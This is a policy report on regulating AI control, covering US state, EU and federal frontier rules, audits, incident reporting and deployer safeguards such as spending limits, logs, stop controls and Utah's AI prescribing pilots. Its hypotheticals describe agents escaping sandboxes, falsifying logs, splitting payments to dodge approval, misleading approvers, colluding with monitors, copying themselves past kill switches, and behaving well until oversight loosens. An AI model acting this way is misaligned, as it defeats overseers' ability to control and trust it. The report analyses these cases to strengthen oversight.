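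### Independent audits

Illinois has gone further than the other two states. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows the law's safety requirements, including its own framework.

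The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the work to be done on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

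An audit of this kind can show that a company runs the monitor it promised, but not necessarily that the monitor would catch an agent trying to avoid it. A company could pass with a monitor that misses half of all sabotage attempts, as long as it hadn't promised better in its framework. To find out how well the monitor catches such agents, the state would have to require a red-team test of it.

The supply of auditors is another limit. A 2025 draft of California's law required annual audits, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed them until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement. Illinois's law requires audits starting about a year and a half after its passage.

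A large developer should be able to afford an audit. If ten auditors work for three months and each costs $350,000 a year, one audit costs $875,000. But the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so skipping the first audit would cost a company at most $125,000 more than paying for it. The $3 million maximum for later violations is a better deterrent.

### The EU's duties for the largest models

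The EU AI Act covers more models than the state laws because it presumes systemic risk at a tenth of their computing threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial methods, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

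A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory to the code's safety chapter must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and explain to the AI Office why the model stays below that level. A company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to.

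The Commission's powers are much stronger than those of the American states. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluation, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Britain's AISI has no comparable power.

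In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not change when the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an auditor should check a model's release date before criticising its developer for missing documents.

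### American testing before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them, as Cameron (2026) explained in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order calls this a "voluntary framework" and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

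People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that American companies' models are exempt if users can download and run them themselves. This is a serious gap for control, because a developer cannot recall a downloaded model, and a user can run it without a monitor. Because the framework focuses on hacking, a model could also pass without anyone testing whether it would work against its operators.

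On 12 June the Commerce Department acted without the framework and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. In practice everyone lost access until the government lifted the restrictions on 1 July. Export controls normally keep technology from foreign buyers, so they are a crude way to deal with a safety problem that could also harm Americans.

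Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE (2026) reports that the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The administration allowed a broad release on about 8 July, 12 days after the limited release.

#### Is this a licensing system?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model. OpenAI agreed to a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic,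 so its consent was not entirely free.

Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion in June. The White House disagrees. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of the CNBC report. The same report found that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models early, which companies had previously decided themselves.

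The critics have the stronger argument about the few companies whose models are best at hacking. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the voluntary review would be risky, and a company that expects punishment for refusing has little choice. The word "licensing" doesn't describe the wider industry well, because many developers fall outside the framework.

The system also lacks the published criteria, deadline and right of appeal that make a licence tolerable. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute permitting compulsory licensing, and predicts that courts will block any attempt to impose it without one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

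Congress could give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to conditions. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would add free-speech protections to any licensing of *model weights*, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed legislation that would create a similar power to block risky training.

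For a research funder, secrecy is the larger problem. The government may learn much from these tests, but the American centre no longer publishes its findings. Conner also asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a British or Canadian institute could lose access under a rule it has not seen.

### The September pact and the FTC inquiry

After reports that AI systems had evaded their makers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 to join a voluntary safety pact. ABC News notes that companies had similarly agreed under President Biden to share details of their models with the Commerce Department's centre and follow its testing guidelines. A pact can start within days, but this one has no announced way of checking compliance, so it provides only the evidence about control that the companies choose to release.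 A useful minimum would be a public list of each company's promises, with deadlines.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI during an inquiry that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

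The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it needs no new law or computing threshold. If a company advertised that its agents cannot leave their sandbox, but its internal records showed three escapes, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. It would have a harder case against a company that made no promises, however weak its sandbox. The inquiry may therefore expose false claims about control without setting any standard that companies must meet.

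### When an agent escapes

Suppose at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a large American developer discovers that an agent escaped its test environment over the weekend. During a routine coding test, the agent reached the internet, broke into another company's server and falsified its own log to hide what it had done. Nobody was hurt. The developer sells the underlying model in the United States and Europe and has signed the EU's code.

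| Regime | Must the developer report? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March |
| New York | Same condition | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Illinois | Same condition | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
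| EU | Yes, if the break-in counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 6 March |
| US executive order and pact | No known duty | – | – |
| FTC | No general duty, but it can demand the records | – | – |

The three states' laws require a report of this incident only because the agent falsified the log. If it had left through a badly configured firewall without deceiving anyone, none of those laws would require a report, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The same definition would exclude OpenAI's incident of September 2026, in which a research model gained limited internet access, unless that model had injured someone or deceived the company in a way that raised the catastrophic risk.

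The state laws exclude deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is sensible because developers might otherwise have to report every successful red-team exercise, which would give them a reason to run fewer. But if an agent escaped from such an evaluation into the real internet, lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion still applied.

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours may start only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a reportable incident occurred. If engineers notice strange traffic on Monday but find the falsified log on Friday, the developer might have until the following Monday to report it. If the agent had reached a hospital's systems and put patients in imminent danger, all three states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

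A simpler rule would cover any unplanned escape from a test environment, whether or not the agent caused harm or deceived anyone. It would produce more reports, including trivial ones, so the first report could be a short form. LawAI, a legal research group, also wants the government to have the power to investigate serious incidents. Without that power, officials have to rely on the company's account of what its agent did.

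### Objections to these rules

Companies complain about following several sets of rules. The law firm bulletin on the RAISE Act calls New York's version another unique state standard, and its 72-hour deadline does differ from California's 15 days. But *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. In the example, the developer could write one report by 4 March and send it to all three states. Each law also lets a company follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, if one ever exists.

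Unpredictable decisions may burden companies more than written rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in June that some in the industry had begun to miss Biden-style regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the federal approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. GPT-5.6's 12 days in limited release were a short delay, but a foreign customer who lost access to a model overnight has good reason to look for another supplier.

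The state laws give little support to the charge that regulatory capture keeps out new competitors, because their most expensive duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A more likely problem is that the leading companies set a low standard for themselves. The California legislature found that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so much of SB 53 turns existing practice into law. In Illinois, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may be lenient to keep a client. The state could instead assign auditors from an approved list and still have the developer pay.

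The shortage of government staff is harder to answer. New York announced the first full-time hire for its oversight office in September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's Attorney General created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A small office can receive incident reports and check that companies publish their documents, but it cannot test a frontier model.

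The government also needs enough testers for the busiest months, which takes more staff than the average workload would. If companies release 12 covered models a year and six people spend 21 working days on each, the work fills about seven full-time jobs. But if three models arrive in the same month, the government needs 18 people at once. Employing them at $350,000 each would cost $6.3 million a year, nearly two-thirds of the American centre's appropriation. They could develop new tests between releases, so some of that money would also pay for research.

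### Which rules depend on public research

Incident reports depend least on new research, because a developer can describe what happened without a scientific standard. Published frameworks depend on it somewhat more, because a reader cannot judge a promise to keep an agent contained without knowing how well each containment method works.

Audits depend more heavily on research. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no accepted standard exists for testing whether a monitor would catch a hostile agent. Free tools such as AISI's ControlArena could become part of such a standard. The EU's tender on loss of control funds similar work. If governments do not fund testing methods, auditors will probably use those developed by the companies they inspect.

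Rules that require a particular safeguard need the most research. Hochul has said that New York could require an AI "kill switch", according to Spangler. It is easy to show that a switch stops a cooperative agent, but harder to show that it stops one that has copied itself to another computer or persuaded a second agent to continue its work. Before requiring a switch, the state could pay a red team to attack several designs and publish how often each one failed.

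States could provide some of the money for this. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Hochul has launched a $55 million AI research centre at Binghamton University. This money is separate from NIST's $55 million, and an auditor would need the centre's project list to tell whether any of its work concerns control.

California's SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support safe and equitable AI and widen researchers' access to computing power. A group of 14 experts and representatives is supposed to design it and estimate its cost by January 2027. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. A legislator who wants the safety rules to produce useful evidence could start by funding the cluster and reserving some of its time for control experiments.

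## Choosing rules for AI agents in use

Rules for model developers leave many decisions to the *deployer*, the person or organisation that runs an agent. One clinic may use a model to summarise incoming letters, while another lets the same model send prescriptions to a pharmacy. A government can therefore regulate deployers as well. Few binding rules do this so far, and most of them cover particular uses of AI, whether or not an agent is involved.

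| Tool | Binding rules | Voluntary or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions and spending | Utah's agreements with individual companies | Singapore's framework |
| Human approval of risky actions | Human oversight of some uses in the EU and South Korea | Singapore's framework |
| Activity logs | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | US guidance on incidents |
| Identifiers and registers | EU register of high-risk systems; China's filing system for algorithms | US work on agent identity |
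| Ability to stop an agent | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | US guidance on incidents |
| Liability | Contract, negligence and product liability law | Special rules for AI |
| Licences and sandboxes | Utah's pilots | Britain's planned sandbox for agents in cyber defence |

### The main laws and guidance

The EU AI Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and running critical infrastructure. Developers must design systems for these uses so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Deployers must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay that could move many of them to as late as December 2027, so deployers should check the current start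 date.

The high-risk list describes uses, so it is awkward to apply to a general-purpose agent. An agent that a firm uses for bookkeeping falls outside the list because paying invoices is not a listed use. If the firm tells the same agent to rank job applicants, it has given the agent a high-risk purpose and may take on the developer's duties as well as its own. A small firm may not know this, and it could hardly meet those duties for a model it did not build.

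South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" AI in fields such as healthcare and lending. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), too little to deter a large company. Since 2022, China has required online services that can influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the regulator. The filing identifies the service but not individual agents or their actions.

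Singapore has the most detailed official guidance on agents, a framework its digital ministry announced in January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, even those they buy from someone else, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records a revision on 20 May, four months after the launch. Few laws could change that quickly, but firms face no fine for ignoring the framework.

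The US approach also relies on voluntary standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The law firm Pillsbury expects the standards to influence government purchasing and the supervision of financial institutions, so they could become hard to avoid. The companies that sell agents know the technology best, but they may also favour standards that their products already meet. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists "cementing U.S. dominance" among its purposes, but that goal is of little help in deciding how strict a standard should be.

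In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for handling misbehaving agents. The practices are mainly for companies that train or test agents but may also apply to deployers. The guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. This definition excludes actions an attacker told the agent to take, so it is close to the narrow meaning of control.

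A deployer may not know at first whether an agent was manipulated. If a bookkeeping agent pays a stranger, the firm could need days to find out whether a hidden instruction in an invoice caused the payment. A reporting rule for deployers should therefore require the same first report either way and leave the cause for a later report.

### Limits on permissions and spending

A deployer can give an agent credentials that work only for certain tools, files or amounts of money. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a person had to approve payments above £500, but the agent could avoid this by splitting a £2,000 payment into four. A daily limit of £2,000 caps the loss. If staff check the accounts every five working days, the agent can lose at most £10,000 between checks.

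A £2,000 spending limit works even if the agent is confused, hijacked or hostile, provided the bank's software enforces it. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to spend more than £2,000 is much weaker, because the agent might ignore it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents on 30 widely used agents to find out what developers disclose about such safeguards. It found eight agents that typically limit what tools can do and nine that run in a sandbox or an isolated virtual computer. For another nine, it found no documented safeguards against harmful actions. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments from developers, so some agents may have safeguards that the index missed. A firm choosing an agent would have the same trouble finding out which safeguards it has.

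Researchers still need a practical way to identify dangerous combinations of permissions. An agent may be safe if it can only read a firm's files or only send email, but an agent that can do both can leak the files. With 20 tools, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, too many for a small firm to test one by one.

### When approval becomes routine

Asking a person to approve risky actions limits harm only if that person would notice a bad one. Some coding agents in the index ask before they edit a file or run a command, while several browser agents ask only before steps such as payments and logins. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, works on its own once a user starts it. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

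Computer Weekly reports that Singapore's framework addresses *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a system that is usually right. Suppose a clerk receives 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is bad. The clerk will see a bad request about once a week and may soon approve everything without reading it.

The firm could measure this by adding two fake bad requests a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days. If the clerk approves 16 of them, the check misses 40 per cent of bad requests. Airports test security staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The firm could also ask for approval only when a supplier is new, which might cut the number of requests from 200 to 10.

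The EU AI Act requires developers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. Control researchers could supply evidence for such a limit by measuring how overseers' accuracy falls as they receive more approval requests. They also need to study misleading requests, since an agent may describe a payment as a routine refund to get it approved. A separate program should therefore write the description from the bank's data.

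### Activity logs and stop controls

Logs let a deployer reconstruct what an agent did. Ten of the 30 agents in the index provide detailed records of their actions, and six show summaries of their reasoning. Twelve have no usage monitoring or only tell users when they reach a usage limit.

The deployer should store the log where the agent cannot change it. Logs also create a privacy risk, because six months of a clinic's records may contain thousands of patients' messages. The clinic could keep its list of the agent's actions longer than the messages. Researchers have not yet established how well an agent's written reasoning reflects why it acted, which matters if a court or an insurer is to rely on that reasoning.

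Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once. A hospital with 40 agents might hesitate to stop one faulty scheduling agent, because the other 39 would stop too. A law should therefore require a separate stop control for each agent.

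Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. The scheduling agent may have cancelled a patient's old appointment without booking a new one. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed *rollbacks*, which would reverse an agent's actions. A hospital can restore an appointment but cannot recall an email, so researchers need to work out which irreversible actions an agent may take.

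### Identifiers and registers

An identifier lets a website or a bank recognise an agent and trace it to whoever is responsible, much as a number plate leads to a car's owner. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent adds a digital signature to every web request. OpenAI creates the signature with a secret key and publishes a second key that any website can use to check it. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that the user authorised a particular purchase.

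No other agent in the index did this. Seven agents had published, stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents told people by default that they were dealing with AI.

Companies that make agents have a commercial reason to hide them, because some websites block agents. Perplexity argues that its assistant, Comet, works like a human assistant and need not follow websites' instructions to automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself. Customers may reasonably want to delegate their shopping, but a shop that cannot recognise an agent cannot hold anyone responsible for what it does. A duty to identify agents would probably meet less resistance if the law also limited websites' right to block all agents.

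The United States does not have a standard for AI agent identity that legislators could require. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on the subject and asked for comments (Smith (2026), in *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*). In late October, NIST was still explaining the principles behind agent identity management systems, according to Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the official Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies have no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

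A public register of every agent would quickly become unmanageable. If a firm gives an agent 20 tasks a day and the agent starts 50 helpers for each, the firm creates 365,000 agents a year. Registering the firm and letting it issue short-lived identifiers to its agents would be more practical. Criminals would not register, but a bank could refuse automated payments without a valid identifier. For that to work, researchers need a reliable way to detect when someone has copied or stolen an identifier.

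### Liability for what an agent does

Liability law makes someone pay after an agent causes harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would probably apply to a firm whose agent orders the wrong goods.

Deciding between the deployer and the developer is harder. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product. The platform's provider cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that American courts have not settled whether a company is responsible for its AI's prescribing errors, mostly because nobody has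 brought the question to them.

The EU's updated product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, and a court can sometimes presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, such as when a firm's AI agent sends money to the wrong account. The Commission also proposed rules to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

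Liability encourages precautions only if the deployer can afford to pay. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a £2 million loss, and an £8,000 monitor would halve that chance for the year. The monitor reduces the expected loss by £10,000, so a firm that would bear the full cost should buy it. A firm with only £500,000 of assets can lose no more than that, so the monitor saves it just £2,500 and it has no financial reason to buy one. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but insurers would need to know how much a monitor reduces the risk, and control research has not yet produced dependable figures.

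### Utah's pilot grants autonomy in stages

In a *regulatory sandbox*, an authority relaxes a rule for a company while supervising the result. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can do this only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026 it began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. The pilot's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months. The company may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's output.

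ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not treat severe acne. If separate software enforces the limit to preapproved treatments, it is a control measure in the narrow sense, because even a system that was trying to harm patients could prescribe nothing worse than an unsuitable cream or gel.

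Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued. For patients 101 to 500, the AI system issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a sample.

Accounts of the review process differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, says two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions. It describes second-stage reviews at least weekly, and a final sample of 10 per cent of each month's prescriptions plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. An auditor should rely on the safety protocol attached to the agreement,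 because the company has to follow it.

According to ABC News, to move to the next stage the company must treat enough patients, reach 95 per cent agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

### How likely is an error to go unseen?

If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong and physicians review *n* of them, the chance that none of those reviewed contains an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table assumes one prescription per patient, independent errors, and physicians who notice every error. For the third stage, it also assumes that the system issues 250 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 25 of them.

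| True error rate | Chance of seeing none in the first 100 | Chance of seeing none in the next 400 | Chance of seeing none in one weekly sample of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost zero | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 2% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 67% | 98% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a bad system, but it has more than a one-in-three chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of patients. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, if physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. If they find none in all 500, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent.

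The first two stages take at least 12 weeks, which leaves at most 40 weeks for the third. In that time, a physician taking weekly samples would check 1,000 of the 10,000 prescriptions, and the chance of missing an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall to 37 per cent. At that rate, the system would have made about ten errors by then, and nine of them would probably be in prescriptions that nobody checked. A monthly 10 per cent sample would find as many errors as a weekly one, but it would find some of them several weeks later.

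Physicians also miss errors. If one physician notices only 80 per cent of them, the chance of missing a 1 per cent error rate in the first stage rises from 37 to 45 per cent. A second physician who works independently lowers that chance to 38 per cent. But two physicians who see the same persuasive explanation from the AI may make the same mistake, so each should form an opinion before reading it.

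The 95 per cent agreement rule is also less demanding than it sounds. A system with which physicians disagree 8 per cent of the time would have an 18 per cent chance of passing a test on 100 patients, because five or fewer disagreements could happen by chance.

#### What counts as an error?

An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the rate of agreement between physicians and an AI system depends on how agreement is defined. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91 per cent of the system's recommendations to renew. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97 per cent of cases.

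Under a 95 per cent rule, Doctronic would fail on the first figure and pass on the second, though both come from the same data. Utah should therefore specify in advance whose opinion counts. The 97 per cent figure also favours the AI, because no second physician looked for mistakes in the cases that the first had approved.

Physicians thought that 31 per cent of the refusals to renew by Doctronic's system were overly cautious. The company said it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the earlier results would then be for a different version of the system. A regulator should require a new round of full review after any significant change, including a change to the underlying model.

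### Objections to the pilots

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot and complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running and later set up a working group with the board. Nolla worked with the state's medical board before the acne pilot launched, which suggests the complaint had some effect.

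The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) warned that such pilots turn human review from a continuous check into an occasional one. The table supports that concern for rare errors. But continuous review is expensive. Nolla's prices start at $4.99 a month, while two reviews cost $15 if a physician earns $150 an hour and needs three minutes per prescription. The company therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the third stage, so the state should check the agreement figures independently.

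So far the stages have been real barriers. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, although it had planned real-time review for only the first 250 patients (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). At about three months, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. An outside red team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

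A state sandbox also cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device and, if so, might have needed federal approval. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, says that authority over clinical AI also remains unsettled in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have their own sandboxes.

The larger gap for control research is that the pilot measures only reliability. The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but a hostile system could behave perfectly for 500 patients and wait until supervision loosened. If it then made one harmful choice in a week, a 10 per cent random sample would miss it nine times out of ten. Limits on what the system can prescribe would still work. Researchers could use simulated patients to test the rest of the arrangement, secretly giving the reviewers a system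 trained to misbehave only after the second stage.

The stages would have to be different for agents that must act quickly. Britain plans a sandbox for agents that defend computer networks, which could give an attacker time to finish if they waited for a person's approval. The regulator could set their stages by type of action instead of by number of cases. An agent might be allowed to disconnect one laptop from the start but need approval to disconnect a hospital's patient records until it had handled hundreds of simulated attacks.

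### Agents that cross borders, work together or run privately

Suppose a French firm's agent, running on an American model, pays a supplier in Singapore through the wrong account. The EU's high-risk rules do not cover the payment, Singapore's framework is voluntary, and the American initiative creates no duties. The contract and the banks' rules would determine who bears the loss. Investigators might need logs from companies in all three countries. If a request for foreign evidence takes eight months and a company deletes its logs after six, the evidence will be gone. Governments could agree to require companies to preserve logs as soon as they hear of an incident.

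When several agents work together, limits on each one may not be enough. Five agents with a daily limit of £2,000 each can spend £10,000 a day between them, so the bank should also set a limit for the whole account. Errors also accumulate when agents work in sequence. If each of five agents gets its part right 99 per cent of the time, the whole job goes wrong about 5 per cent of the time. A victim should not have to work out which agent failed, so the law could let the victim claim from the firm that started the job, which could then recover the money from the other firms involved.

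One agent can also monitor another, but the two may share a weakness. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches might fall for the same trick or, in the worst case, cooperate with the agent. Researchers need to measure how much safer a monitor from a different family is. ARIA's Scaling Trust programme funds related work on agents that have no reason to trust one another.

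Someone who runs an openly available model on a private computer can avoid most of these rules, because no company keeps a log, issues an identifier or can stop the agent from outside. The government could still regulate the services the agent uses, for example by requiring banks to detect automated payments. But the agent could use its owner's ordinary login, and a bank that wanted to exclude it would have to ask every customer to prove they were human. Researchers would first have to find a way for people to do that without revealing who they are to every website they visit.
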